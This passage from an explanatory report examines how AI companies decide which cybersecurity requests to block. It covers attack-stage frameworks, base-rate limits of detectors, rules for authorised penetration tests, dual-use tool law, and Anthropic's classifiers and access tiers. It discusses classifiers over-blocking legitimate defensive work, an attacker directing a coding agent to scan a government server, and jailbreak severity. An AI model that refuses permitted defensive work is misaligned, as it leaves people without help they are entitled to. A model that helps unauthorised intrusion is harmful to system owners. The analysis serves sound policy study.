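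Feffer and colleagues found that the drawbacks of rules requiring a strict sequence often outweighed the benefits. This is a practical argument against basing decisions on an action's position in the kill chain. Defenders learned a good deal from which actions occurred together, even when they ignored the order.

How ambiguous a technique is also depends on what the observer can see. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Ambiguous Techniques Overview* describes how a technique can move from one context category to another as the observer gets more information. In a follow-up project, *Context to Confidence*, Cunningham and Feffer (2026) looked for the smallest set of logs that would let a defender separate malicious from benign use. They scored each kind of log on six measures, including how much noise it produces and whether it reveals anything about intent. Participating companies checked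 the scoring method, but Cunningham and Feffer still ask defenders to try it and report any change in false alarms and missed detections. The method is a reasoned way to collect context, but there is little evidence so far on how many errors it prevents.

### Scanning

ATT&CK lists vulnerability scanning (probing machines for known weaknesses) as a form of Active Scanning under the Reconnaissance tactic. But MITRE's *Vulnerability Scanning* (2019) lists the same activity as a defence. It advises organisations to scan their internet-facing systems regularly and quickly patch any critical flaws they find.

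The choice of tool does not distinguish attacks from ordinary work either. MITRE's entry on the technique lists the hacking group APT41, which used a commercial scanner. It also covers the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, in which the attacker told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to scan a tax-authority server with an open-source scanner. An employee of the tax authority could have given the agent the same instruction.

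To judge a scan, defenders need to know who is responsible for the machines and where the scan comes from. A security team can recognise its own scanner by its network address and schedule. The same traffic from an unfamiliar address probably comes from a stranger, though it could be from a tester with permission, whose position depends on the rules for authorised attacks. Even hostile reconnaissance is often not worth pursuing. MITRE's *Detection of Scan Databases* (2025) covers attackers who look up other people's scan results in public databases. MITRE warns that this activity may be very common and produce many false alarms, and suggests that defenders concentrate on related stages such as Initial Access. This gives some support to the idea that a model should be more lenient about early stages, but the reason is that they are hard to distinguish from ordinary activity, and they can still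 be harmful.

### Fuzzing

ATT&CK has no entry for fuzzing and mentions it only under exploit development, a technique in the Resource Development tactic. A company that refused requests by ATT&CK technique would have to classify fuzzing as exploit development, even when the user only wanted to find and fix bugs.

Developers commonly fuzz a program, sort through the crashes and patch the flaws that caused them. *Fuzz to the Future* (2024) describes fuzzing as a premier method of finding bugs over the previous decade. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes open-source software continuously. An attacker can run the same fuzzer on the same program as a developer and get the same crash, but then writes an exploit instead of a patch.

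The eventual victim usually has no context, because attackers can fuzz a copy of the program on their own computers. MITRE notes that much exploit development happens outside the target's view, and advises defenders to look for the use of the exploit instead. An AI company can have earlier evidence, because its model may receive a request for help with fuzzing long before anyone attacks a real system. But the request often won't show whether the user maintains the program, and the company can't see what the user will do with a crash unless the user comes back for help.

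### Scripting

Scripting falls under Execution, the tactic that covers running an attacker's code. MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2020) entry for PowerShell notes that attackers can use it to download and run programs without saving them to disk. But PowerShell comes with Windows, and MITRE points out that most systems have some built-in way to run commands and scripts. *Living off the Land*, a guide from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), calls PowerShell a legitimate network administration tool while also explaining how to defend against its misuse.

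The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1059.001 PowerShell* assesses a Microsoft alert for attempts to run code remotely on domain controllers, the servers that handle sign-ins on a Windows network. The alert may misfire because legitimate work on those servers also comes from administrators' workstations, IT staff and service accounts (accounts used by programs). Knowing which account ran the code is of limited help, since an attacker using an administrator's stolen password appears in the logs as that administrator. Defenders then need to look at related events, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar place shortly before the code ran.

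MITRE's advice on prevention still allows ordinary administration. It recommends allowing only signed scripts where possible, so that scripts run only if someone the organisation trusts has approved them. It also recommends removing unneeded scripting tools and restricting access to sensitive functions. An organisation can enforce these limits because it controls its own computers. An AI company could apply similar limits to an agent running on its servers, but not to a script that a user copies out of a chat.

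### Why accurate detectors raise false alarms

Ordinary work causes detectors so much trouble because it is far more common than attacks. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains the mathematics, starting with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do.

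For intrusion detection, let I mean that an event is part of an intrusion and A that the detector raises an alarm. The symbol ¬ means "not", and a vertical bar means "given". The chance that an alarm is real is then

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I)]

P(A|I) is the detection rate, the share of intrusions that the detector catches. P(A|¬I) is the false alarm rate, the share of benign events that it flags. P(I) is the base rate, the share of all events that belong to intrusions.

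Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users and 1,000,000 log records a day. The site has two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002. Putting this rate into the formula gives the following results.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
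| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Missing 30% of intrusions has little effect on how far an analyst can trust an alarm, but a higher false alarm rate greatly reduces that trust. If ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day. A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 then produces about 100 false alarms a day alongside two real ones. Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention well before that point. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false.

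Axelsson acknowledged that the probabilities were subjective, that using ten records as the unit was a simplification, and that some kinds of intrusion are easier to detect than others. Different assumptions would change the percentages in the table, but false alarms would still dominate as long as intrusions were rare compared with the detector's mistakes.

Yang, Chen and colleagues found much the same thing in data from a working security team. Their paper, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, although software handled some of these automatically from 2020. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed.

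Another 49% were what Yang and colleagues call benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched what happened but the activity had a legitimate explanation. An alert about an outdated version of Java, for instance, may be accurate, but the organisation may need that version to run an old program. Many of the security staff whom Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed for *99% False Positives* thought that most of what people call false positives are benign triggers.

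This finding is a serious problem for refusals based on stage labels. A better classifier can mislabel fewer requests, but it can't eliminate benign triggers, because their labels are already correct. Software that assigned ATT&CK techniques perfectly would still flag the administrator's script, and only further context could clear it.

One break-in at the supercomputing centre shows how context helps. In November 2021 an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database, after failing to connect to several other machines the day before. The attacker used the server to scan at least 250 outside machines and make 1,069 login attempts. Of the roughly 1,100 alerts in Yang and colleagues' reconstruction, only one concerned the attacker's own address, and the rest concerned the compromised server. Outsiders scan the centre all the time, but it was unusual for one of the centre's own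 servers to scan outside machines.

The centre is a single organisation with an unusually open network, and the data exclude alerts from software on individual machines, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Four of the 11 successful attacks during the period could not be detected from the network alerts.

### From alerts to refusals

The base-rate argument applies directly to an AI assistant if attackers are a small share of its users. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 security requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 99 requests from attackers and about 10,000 from everyone else.

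However, the base rate can vary greatly between kinds of request. If half the requests to encrypt a whole file system in a non-standard way came from criminals, the same classifier would be right about 99% of the requests it blocked in that category. The base-rate argument therefore counts mainly against broad labels such as Execution or Reconnaissance, which cover much ordinary work. To apply it, a company needs to know what share of the requests in each category comes from attackers. Irregular's rating of how often legitimate users make a request isn't enough to work this out, because a request that is rare among legitimate users may be even rarer among attackers.

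Axelsson's conclusion about usefulness does not carry over so easily. His limit was the patience of the person who reads the alarms, and software can refuse 10,000 legitimate requests a day without losing patience. The cost falls on the users instead. If p is the chance that a flagged request is malicious, refusing is worthwhile on average when

p × (harm prevented) > (1 − p) × (cost to a legitimate user)

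If p is 1%, as in the example, refusing does more good than harm only if refusing one malicious request prevents more than 99 times the harm that refusing one legitimate request causes. That may be true when the attack could shut down a hospital. It is less likely when the attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere, or when the legitimate user is trying to contain a break-in, as Hugging Face's staff were.

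A mistaken alert is also easier to correct than a mistaken refusal. When an analyst closes an alert about a backup script, the backup has usually run anyway, and the administrator may never hear about it. A refusal stops the administrator's work immediately, and the AI company may never learn of the mistake. Security teams can also write exceptions for work they recognise. One rule that Virkud and colleagues describe flags the erasure of Windows logs but excludes common cases where administrators do this legitimately. An AI company serves many organisations, and an exception that is safe in one may help an attacker in another.

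A security team knows who works for the organisation, which machines it owns and what normal activity looks like, while a chat model usually has only what the user tells it. An agent working inside a company's systems has access to more, including files, network addresses and the results of its earlier actions. Models also have some evidence that security teams lack, because users often explain what they are trying to achieve and may ask for help before they touch a target.

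Base rates can also make a poor safeguard look good. When attacks are rare, nearly every event that passes without an alarm is innocent, whether or not the detector works. At Axelsson's imaginary site, a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99.998% of records. An AI company could likewise truthfully report that almost all the requests its model answers are harmless, even if its safeguards caught no attackers. The share of malicious requests that the safeguards stop is a better measure, but the company can estimate it only if it has another way to identify malicious requests.

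Defenders can also wait for more evidence before acting on a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that set how long to wait, since responding every time is costly when few users are attackers. A user who has asked a model for a script will not wait days while the company gathers evidence, but the company can let the model answer and then review the account's later activity, as AI providers' monitoring does. This works best when the answer alone can do little damage. If the user has asked an agent to wipe a hospital's servers, decisive evidence may arrive only after the agent has wiped them.

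## The rules for authorised attacks

Some of the intrusions that security teams detect are carried out by testers their employer has hired. In a penetration test, testers try to break into a system with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. A red-team exercise also tests whether staff would notice the attack and stop it. Both use real attack methods, often on systems in daily use, so their stages look the same as those of a criminal attack. Testers and their clients rely on written agreements to distinguish authorised attacks from crimes.

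### Tests that cover every stage

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) sets out the four phases that NIST, the US standards agency, recommends for a penetration test: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During discovery, testers scan the client's machines and collect employees' names. During the attack, they exploit the flaws they have found, and if they get in, they may install more tools and start discovery again from the new position. A federal contract template in GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)* still lists the guide.

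The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires significant banks to undergo a test of this kind at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Central Bank, or ECB (2025), updated TIBER-EU, a framework under which testers imitate the attackers most likely to threaten a particular bank, to match the act. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which took effect that July, sets out the detailed requirements.

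The regulation's preamble describes six phases much like those of the Cyber Kill Chain, from reconnaissance to "actions on target", where testers reach the data named in the test plan. Testers get at least 12 weeks to carry out all six. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can continue. The bank wants to know whether its staff would notice an intruder moving between its servers, and it can't find out if the test ends when the testers fail to get in. A model that refused everything labelled Lateral Movement would therefore refuse to help with work that EU law requires.

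### Permission and scope

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which experienced testers wrote for their profession, tells testers not to start until the client has signed a "Permission to Test" document. According to PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, this document states the scope, and by signing it the client acknowledges that testing may make systems unstable. The equivalent in the NIST guide is a set of rules of engagement, which the test team's leader and the client's senior management both sign. Scarfone and colleagues point out that these rules authorise actions that the organisation's policies usually prohibit, such as attacking its systems.

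PTES separates the scope, which defines what the testers will attack, from the rules of engagement, which define how they will do it. Testers must check for themselves that the client owns every machine in scope, because a wrong address could lead them to attack a hospital's or government agency's systems. They also need separate permission from any outside company that hosts the client's systems, since a cloud provider may keep several customers' data on the same hardware. Scarfone and colleagues recommend looking up the owners of internet addresses in public registration records and writing an "exclude list" of systems that the testers must not attack.

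Testers with a genuine letter of authorisation can still be arrested if the client's power to give permission is disputed. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire inside the county courthouse at night. The testers carried a letter proving that the state's court administration had hired them, but the sheriff maintained that the state could not authorise a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020.

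The EU regulation also restricts who may carry out a test. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such testing and at least two more testers with two years each. The testing firm must supply CVs, certificates and five references, and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. In exceptional circumstances, a bank that can't find a qualified firm may hire one that doesn't meet all these requirements, but it must reduce the extra risk and record how.

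### Which actions are off limits

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) links these rules to attack-lifecycle frameworks most explicitly. Before a test begins, the testers write a plan that lists the techniques they may and may not use, and they describe each attack scenario's techniques in line with ATT&CK. The labels give the bank and the testers a common vocabulary, but they still have to decide what to permit. The guidance also leaves testers some freedom to improvise with techniques that are not in the plan. Changes to the plan itself need approval, so the people involved, who talk at least once a week, have to judge when improvising becomes a change to the plan.

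Some limits are the same for every test. The table shows the main ones and what each restricts.

| Limit | Source | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| No unauthorised destruction of equipment | European Commission; ECB | Effect |
| No uncontrolled changes to data or systems | European Commission; ECB | Effect |
| No deliberate interruption of critical functions | European Commission; ECB | Effect |
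| Denial-of-service tests only on a separate copy of the live system | PTES | Effect |
| No viewing or downloading of protected personal data | PTES | Effect |
| No unauthorised testing of systems outside the scope | European Commission; ECB | Target |
| No unauthorised disclosure of the results | European Commission; ECB | Use of information |
| No blackmail, threats or bribery of employees | ECB | Treatment of people |

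None of these limits rules out a stage of an attack. The first four overlap with ATT&CK's Impact tactic, but they are qualified by the words "unauthorised", "uncontrolled" and "deliberate". Copying data out of the bank, which ATT&CK would label Exfiltration, can be part of the test. The ECB's guidance only requires the testers to explain how they will keep the data secure while they do it.

Stages do affect how closely the client supervises the work. Scarfone and colleagues rate reviewing documents and settings as minimal risk, identifying and analysing targets as moderate, and confirming a flaw by exploiting it as high. The higher the risk, the more the testers should coordinate with the client. But they add that circumstances can reverse this order and that the system's importance also matters. They treat stage as a rough guide to the care a test needs, similar to how Irregular uses stages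 as a first estimate in its ratings.

A client can also choose to have the test stop at a particular stage. PTES suggests asking clients in advance whether testers who have broken into a machine should look for further weaknesses on it, try to gain full control of it, or try to crack the passwords stored there. Some clients may permit all of this and others none of it, so an AI company could not turn the terms of one contract into a rule for everyone.

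### Handling data, stopping and cleaning up

Testers often have to prove that they reached sensitive records without reading them. PTES compares this to showing that a vault is open while leaving the money inside. A tester can take a screenshot of a database's structure, or show a list of files without opening any, if the file names reveal nothing personal. In the furniture-retailer example, a hired tester and a criminal could follow the same path to the customer database, but the tester would stop there and take a screenshot.

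Scarfone and colleagues also want the rules of engagement to include criteria for halting the test and a procedure for restarting it. If testers discover a real intruder, they should report it immediately and leave the affected systems alone while the organisation responds. In a TIBER-EU test, a small "control team" inside the bank knows about the exercise and can halt it at any time if it causes or might cause damage. According to PTES, testers who come across illegal material, such as images of child abuse, should notify the police before the client and should not take the client's direction on the matter.

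The EU regulation requires testers to clean up after an attack by deleting stolen passwords, shutting down their command-and-control channels and removing their backdoors. It also lists "scope and date kill switches", which stop the testers' software from running on the wrong systems or after the agreed date. These switches are useful because they do not depend on a tester remembering the limits during an attack.

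These precautions reduce the risk of a test but do not remove it. Scarfone and colleagues accept that even experienced testers can damage a system. The standards record what professionals consider good practice, but none measures how many accidents each precaution prevents.

### How the law treats dual-use tools

Testers need scanners, password crackers and exploit code, but many countries have made it a crime to supply such tools for unlawful use. Their legislators had to distinguish criminal tools from professional ones, even though the same program may be both.

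Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which countries signed in Budapest in 2001, covers making, selling or obtaining a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes, if the person also intends someone to use it for one of them. Tools for authorised testing or for protecting a system are exempt. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* records that the drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but expected that prosecutors could hardly ever prove this. They also rejected a rule covering every tool regardless of design, and settled on "primarily" as a compromise. Two later protocols, on racist acts and electronic evidence, leave Article 6 unchanged (Council of Europe, 2025). The United Nations adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024, with a similar offence and exemption.

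British law goes further. Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to supply a tool intending that someone will use it for a computer crime, or merely "believing that it is likely to be used" for one. The second offence worries people who publish security tools, because anyone who puts a popular scanner online can foresee that some of its users will be criminals.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) tries to limit the problem by reminding prosecutors in its guidance that some programs have both legitimate and criminal uses. It directs them to consider whether the developer made the tool solely for crime and whether it has a wide legitimate market. In *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'* (2020), the CyberUp Campaign, which wants to reform the Act, welcomed an update to the guidance but objected that only a change in the law would give researchers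 confidence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers. Such a defence would mainly help people who access systems without permission to find flaws, and would not necessarily change the rule on tools.

Germany had a similar argument over section 202c of its criminal code. Since 2007 this section has made it a crime to prepare certain computer offences by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. Security professionals feared that it covered their everyday tools, and three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court dismissed the complaints in May 2009 because it found that the law did not threaten the work they described. It explained that the section covers a program only if the developer wrote or modified it to commit such an offence and that purpose is outwardly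 recognisable. Being suitable for crime is not enough. Testers who obtain real malware for an authorised test also do not break this law, because they are not preparing a crime.

In November 2024 the German justice ministry proposed a separate exemption for researchers who enter a system to find and report a flaw. The governing coalition collapsed within days. In 2025 the next coalition promised legal certainty for security research.

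The US Justice Department's May 2022 policy on access to computers tells federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* quotes the definition, which covers people who access a computer only to look for, investigate or fix a security flaw in good faith. Researchers must also try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The department warned that calling something research does not excuse bad faith, for instance when someone finds a flaw and then extorts the system's owner. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing.

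These rules all depend on purpose, not on the stage at which an attacker would use the tool. A court usually learns about purpose afterwards, from messages, payments and what the defendant did next, but a model has to decide before most of that evidence exists. The German test is the easiest to apply in advance, since a program's design sometimes reveals its purpose. The purpose is clear when a user requests software that encrypts a stranger's files and displays a ransom demand, but much less clear when the request is for a scanner.

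### The dispute over publishing attack tools

Security professionals can legally publish many tools, but they disagree about whether they should. For example, the French programmer Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz in 2011 to show that attackers could recover passwords from the memory of a Windows computer. Delpy had warned Microsoft, which did not regard the problem as serious. In 2013 Microsoft released a version of Windows that no longer kept those passwords in readable form by default. By then attackers had adopted the tool. The NotPetya malware, which caused billions of dollars of damage in 2017, used code derived from it.

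People who favour publication argue that vendors often fix a weakness only after someone demonstrates it in public. They say secrecy would leave small companies and hospitals worse equipped than well-funded attackers, because only the attackers can write their own tools. Public code also lets security teams study an attack and write detection rules before they face it. Official guidance has long assumed that such tools are available. Scarfone and colleagues describe a free collection of more than 300 security tools, including password crackers and the exploitation toolkit Metasploit, as a resource for testers.

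Critics reply that most attackers are not well funded. A polished public tool saves them the work of building one, and Hutchins and colleagues' defence strategy depended on that work being expensive. Organisations can take months to install a fix, so attackers may benefit from the tool before defenders do. Groups that use the same public tool are also harder to tell apart. Many critics accept that researchers should describe a weakness and publish ways to detect it, and object only to releasing a finished tool that anyone can run.

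The two sides disagree mainly about how much work a release saves attackers and how quickly defenders can use it, both of which depend on the tool. A short demonstration that a flaw exists may persuade a vendor to fix it and still leave an attacker with much to do, while a reliable program that evades antivirus software saves the attacker that work. CyberDualEval's experts drew a similar distinction between proofs of concept, and an AI company would do better to use it than to adopt a general position on offensive tools.

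Selling only to approved customers is a compromise, but it can fail. The makers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for red teams, vet their buyers, yet criminals have used pirated copies for years. An AI company that runs its model only on its own servers has an advantage because it can close a customer's account, while a software vendor can't recall a stolen copy.

### What an assistant can take from these rules

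A human tester can show a contract, and the parties to it can phone each other, but a model usually has only the user's claim. If a user uploads a signed letter, the model can read it but can't easily tell whether it is genuine, whether the signer had the authority to approve the test, or whether the user is one of the testers it names. The Iowa arrests show that the signer's authority can be hard to establish even for officials on the scene. AI companies can verify some users' identities in advance, but a verified professional still needs permission for each new target. How far models accept such claims is an empirical question.

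The limits on effects are easier to adopt, because they apply no matter who is asking. By default, an agent that reaches a database could record that it got in and leave the customer records unopened. It could ask before it changes or deletes anything, keep a log of its commands, and stop if it finds signs of another intruder. These limits would be a small burden on honest testers, since their contracts often require the same. They would hinder someone who wanted to steal or destroy data, but would not stop a criminal who used the agent only to find a way in and then did the rest by hand.

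Scope limits can work similarly if something other than the model enforces them. A testing firm could give its agent a list of permitted addresses and an end date, and software around the agent could block everything else, much like the kill switches in the EU regulation. This protects the client from an agent that acts outside the agreed systems, but a user could still get around it with a false list unless the AI company also checks who owns the addresses. A chat assistant that only writes a script can't enforce these limits, because it doesn't control where the user runs the script.

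Testers could also tell the AI company about a test in advance. Under the ECB's guidance, they already give the bank's control team their internet addresses, domain names and other identifying details so that the team can distinguish the test from a real attack. With the same information, an AI company could make fewer mistakes when reviewing the testers' activity.

However, secrecy makes authorisation harder to verify. A TIBER-EU test is supposed to surprise the bank's defenders, and the regulation restricts knowledge of it to the control team, the bank's management, the testers, the threat-intelligence provider and the supervising authority. If an AI company called the bank's security desk to check a user's story, the staff would truthfully say they knew of no test, and the call might reveal it to them. The testers also refer to the bank by a code name, so their requests may not identify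 the target. Unless the bank agrees to include the AI company among those informed, requests from the best-documented tests in the industry may resemble those of someone who will not say whose network they are attacking.

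## What AI companies block and for whom

An AI company can rarely confirm that a system's owner has agreed to a particular security test. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore combine three controls. A usage policy sets out what customers may do. Safety classifiers block some kinds of request by default. Access tiers relax those blocks to different degrees for approved users whose identity and work the company has checked. The controls are based on different principles, so a classifier may block work that the usage policy allows.

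### Usage policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes authorisation the main test. It forbids customers to look for vulnerabilities, break into systems or bypass monitoring tools without permission. It exempts research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, as well as bug bounty programmes, in which organisations reward outsiders for reporting flaws. A tester hired by the furniture retailer may therefore use Claude to move between its servers, but a criminal may not.

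The bans on creating malware and on denial-of-service attacks do not state this condition. But the exemption applies to the whole section, so it appears to let a red team write malware for an authorised test. A separate rule forbids helping to destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power grids and medical devices.

OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy forbids customers from using its services to compromise an information system. It counts dual-use work as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds it. For example, a tester hired to test one server would exceed their authorisation by testing another.

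Other developers' rules are shorter and contain little about authorised testing. The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids content that facilitates phishing, malware or the disruption of other people's services, but allows exceptions for purposes such as education and science. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3, a family of models from 2024, forbids creating malicious code. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes the licence clause that binds Llama 3 users to this policy. It also quotes Hugging Face's content policy, which restricts material designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them.

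Anyone can download Llama 3 and run it on their own computer. Meta can take legal action against people who break the licence, but it can't check who users are or put a classifier between them and the model.

None of these policies allows or blocks requests according to the stage of an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on authorisation, as professional testers do, but their classifiers have to work from the content of the request.

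### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic offers its most capable models in two forms. Claude Fable is open to all customers, and Claude Mythos is the same underlying model with looser safeguards for approved ones. In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of what the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should block. It sorts cybersecurity work into four categories:

- Prohibited use covers actions that offer far more to attackers than to defenders, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of these requests.
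- High-risk dual use covers actions that could do great harm but that professional testers perform routinely, such as developing an exploit. Anthropic expected to block these on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it trusts.
- Low-risk dual use covers actions that tend to help defence more than attack, such as scanning public systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
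- Benign use covers ordinary defensive and IT work, such as installing patches. Any block here is probably a mistake.

The categories resemble groups of ATT&CK tactics. The table matches Anthropic's examples to the tactics by meaning.

| ATT&CK tactic | Closest category | Examples from Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Low-risk | Scanning public systems; identifying people and networks |
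| Resource Development | Prohibited or high-risk | Prohibited: malware and attack servers. High-risk: exploit development |
| Initial Access | Prohibited or high-risk | Prohibited: phishing that delivers malware. High-risk: exploiting a flaw to get in |
| Execution | No entry of its own | |
| Persistence | Mostly high-risk | High-risk: persistence in general. Prohibited: backdoors and rootkits |
| Privilege Escalation | High-risk | Gaining greater control of a system |
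| Stealth and Defense Impairment | Prohibited | Bypassing antivirus software; tampering with logs |
| Credential Access | Mostly high-risk | High-risk: guessing or stealing passwords. Prohibited: malware that steals them |
| Discovery | No entry of its own | |
| Lateral Movement | Mostly high-risk | High-risk: moving between machines. Prohibited: worms, which spread by themselves |
| Collection | No entry of its own | |
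| Command and Control | Prohibited | Covert channels to an infected machine |
| Exfiltration | Prohibited | Moving stolen data out of its owner's control |
| Impact | Prohibited | Wiping data; extortion; denial of service |

A company could use this table to explain its policy to a security team, since most tactics have an obvious place in it. The exceptions are Execution, Discovery and Collection, which cover things every administrator does, such as running scripts and listing the machines on a network. Most of Anthropic's entries are also narrower than a tactic.

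### Where the match breaks down

Anthropic's categories do not become stricter as an attack progresses. It prohibits malware development, which an attacker can finish before contacting the victim, but treats lateral movement inside the victim's network as high-risk dual use. Professional testers can use an access tier to get permission for lateral movement.

Anthropic says it decides whether to prohibit an action by weighing its value to attackers against its value to defenders. Two of Irregular's five ratings, Offensive Risk and Defensive Benefit, measure much the same things. ATT&CK records neither, so Anthropic must have made this judgment separately, even for prohibited items that closely match an ATT&CK tactic.

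Those judgements are open to challenge. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, including defence evasion and exfiltration, but prohibits them because they could do great harm and often appear in real attacks. Attackers may still benefit more than defenders. A red team that slips past one client's antivirus software finds one gap to close, while a criminal may be able to use the same method against thousands of victims. But frequent appearance in real attacks is a weak reason by itself, since attackers also routinely scan networks and sign in with valid accounts. Anthropic gives no measurements of how much either side benefits.

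Among the activities Anthropic prohibits, living off the land is especially hard to recognise because attackers use the victim's own programs. Anthropic lists it as a form of defence evasion but lists general IT administration as benign. Defenders often need to examine the surrounding events to tell the two apart, but a classifier may have only a request for a PowerShell script.

The target can also change the risk category. Anthropic treats finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find as low-risk, but it puts security assessments of industrial control systems, interbank payment systems and the core of telephone networks in the high-risk category. It prohibits manipulating a physical process, such as a town's water treatment. An ATT&CK tactic does not show what the computer under attack is used for.

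Restrictions also depend on what the user wants from the material. Anthropic classes reverse engineering malware (taking a malicious program apart to see how it works) as benign but prohibits debugging malware. An incident responder and a malware author might paste in the same code and ask what a function does. The difference may become clear only when one of them asks why the program fails to run. After the July 2026 break-in, commercial guardrails blocked requests from Hugging Face's staff, who were doing work that Anthropic lists as benign.

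Anthropic prohibits exfiltration, which means moving stolen data from its owner's devices to devices outside the owner's control. This excludes a retailer's nightly backup to its own server. The distinction is sensible, but the model needs information about who owns both machines to apply it. The category of a vulnerability-finding request depends partly on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw, so the same request can change category over time.

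### What the classifiers actually block

Because classifiers make mistakes, a request's category does not fully determine whether it is blocked. Anthropic makes its classifiers err toward blocking by setting what it calls a "safety margin", so a request must look clearly safe to pass. A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. When it redeployed the model in July 2026, it acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and promised to refine the classifier.

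According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, a small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity and picks out conversations that seem related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines those conversations, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained this classifier mostly on long tasks carried out by agents, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

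On most interfaces, the system passes a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The classifiers fired so consistently on Anthropic's tests of cyber ability that the company expects Fable 5.1 to perform about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. The block therefore mainly withholds the newer model's additional ability. Attackers, and administrators who trigger the block by mistake, may still get useful help from Opus 4.8. Opus models also have their own cyber safeguards, which can block the request again.

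The same document records the main change since July. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but blocks the search in compiled binaries, the form in which most users receive software. Anthropic's reason is that attackers often lack the source code and have to work from the binary. The distinction is useful because it depends only on the type of file supplied and requires no information about the user. But it's an imperfect guide to intent, because anyone can download the source code of an open-source program, and a hospital checking software it has bought may have only the binary.

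The revised safeguards flagged every harmful example in one of Anthropic's test sets, which shows that they detect the kinds of misuse Anthropic included. To check whether they also blocked defensive work, the company sampled cyber-related traffic from two earlier models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5. Because the traffic came from real use, this test represents ordinary requests better than invented examples would. But it would miss errors where the grader and the safeguards' classifier both misclassified a defensive session as an attack.

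Anthropic set a wide margin around what Fable 5.1 blocks because the model is more capable than its predecessors. A defender could therefore send the same request to two Claude models and be blocked only by the stronger one. An attack-stage label can't explain this difference because it describes the user's action, not the model's ability.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) still separates a public model with safeguards from a version for approved customers.

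Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, also doesn't use attack stages. It considers how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers could discover it. Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been severe, but one that revealed it today would score zero because every scanner detects it.

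### Anthropic's access tiers

Anthropic's high-risk category is mostly work that professional testers do, so blocking it for everyone would leave them without help. Anthropic's first solution was a single level of access for approved users. It let them do high-risk dual-use work but still blocked prohibited uses such as ransomware development, according to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. A separate programme, Project Glasswing, gave Claude Mythos to a small group of organisations that secure critical software.

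On 6 October 2026, Anthropic combined the two programmes (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the new programme's three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
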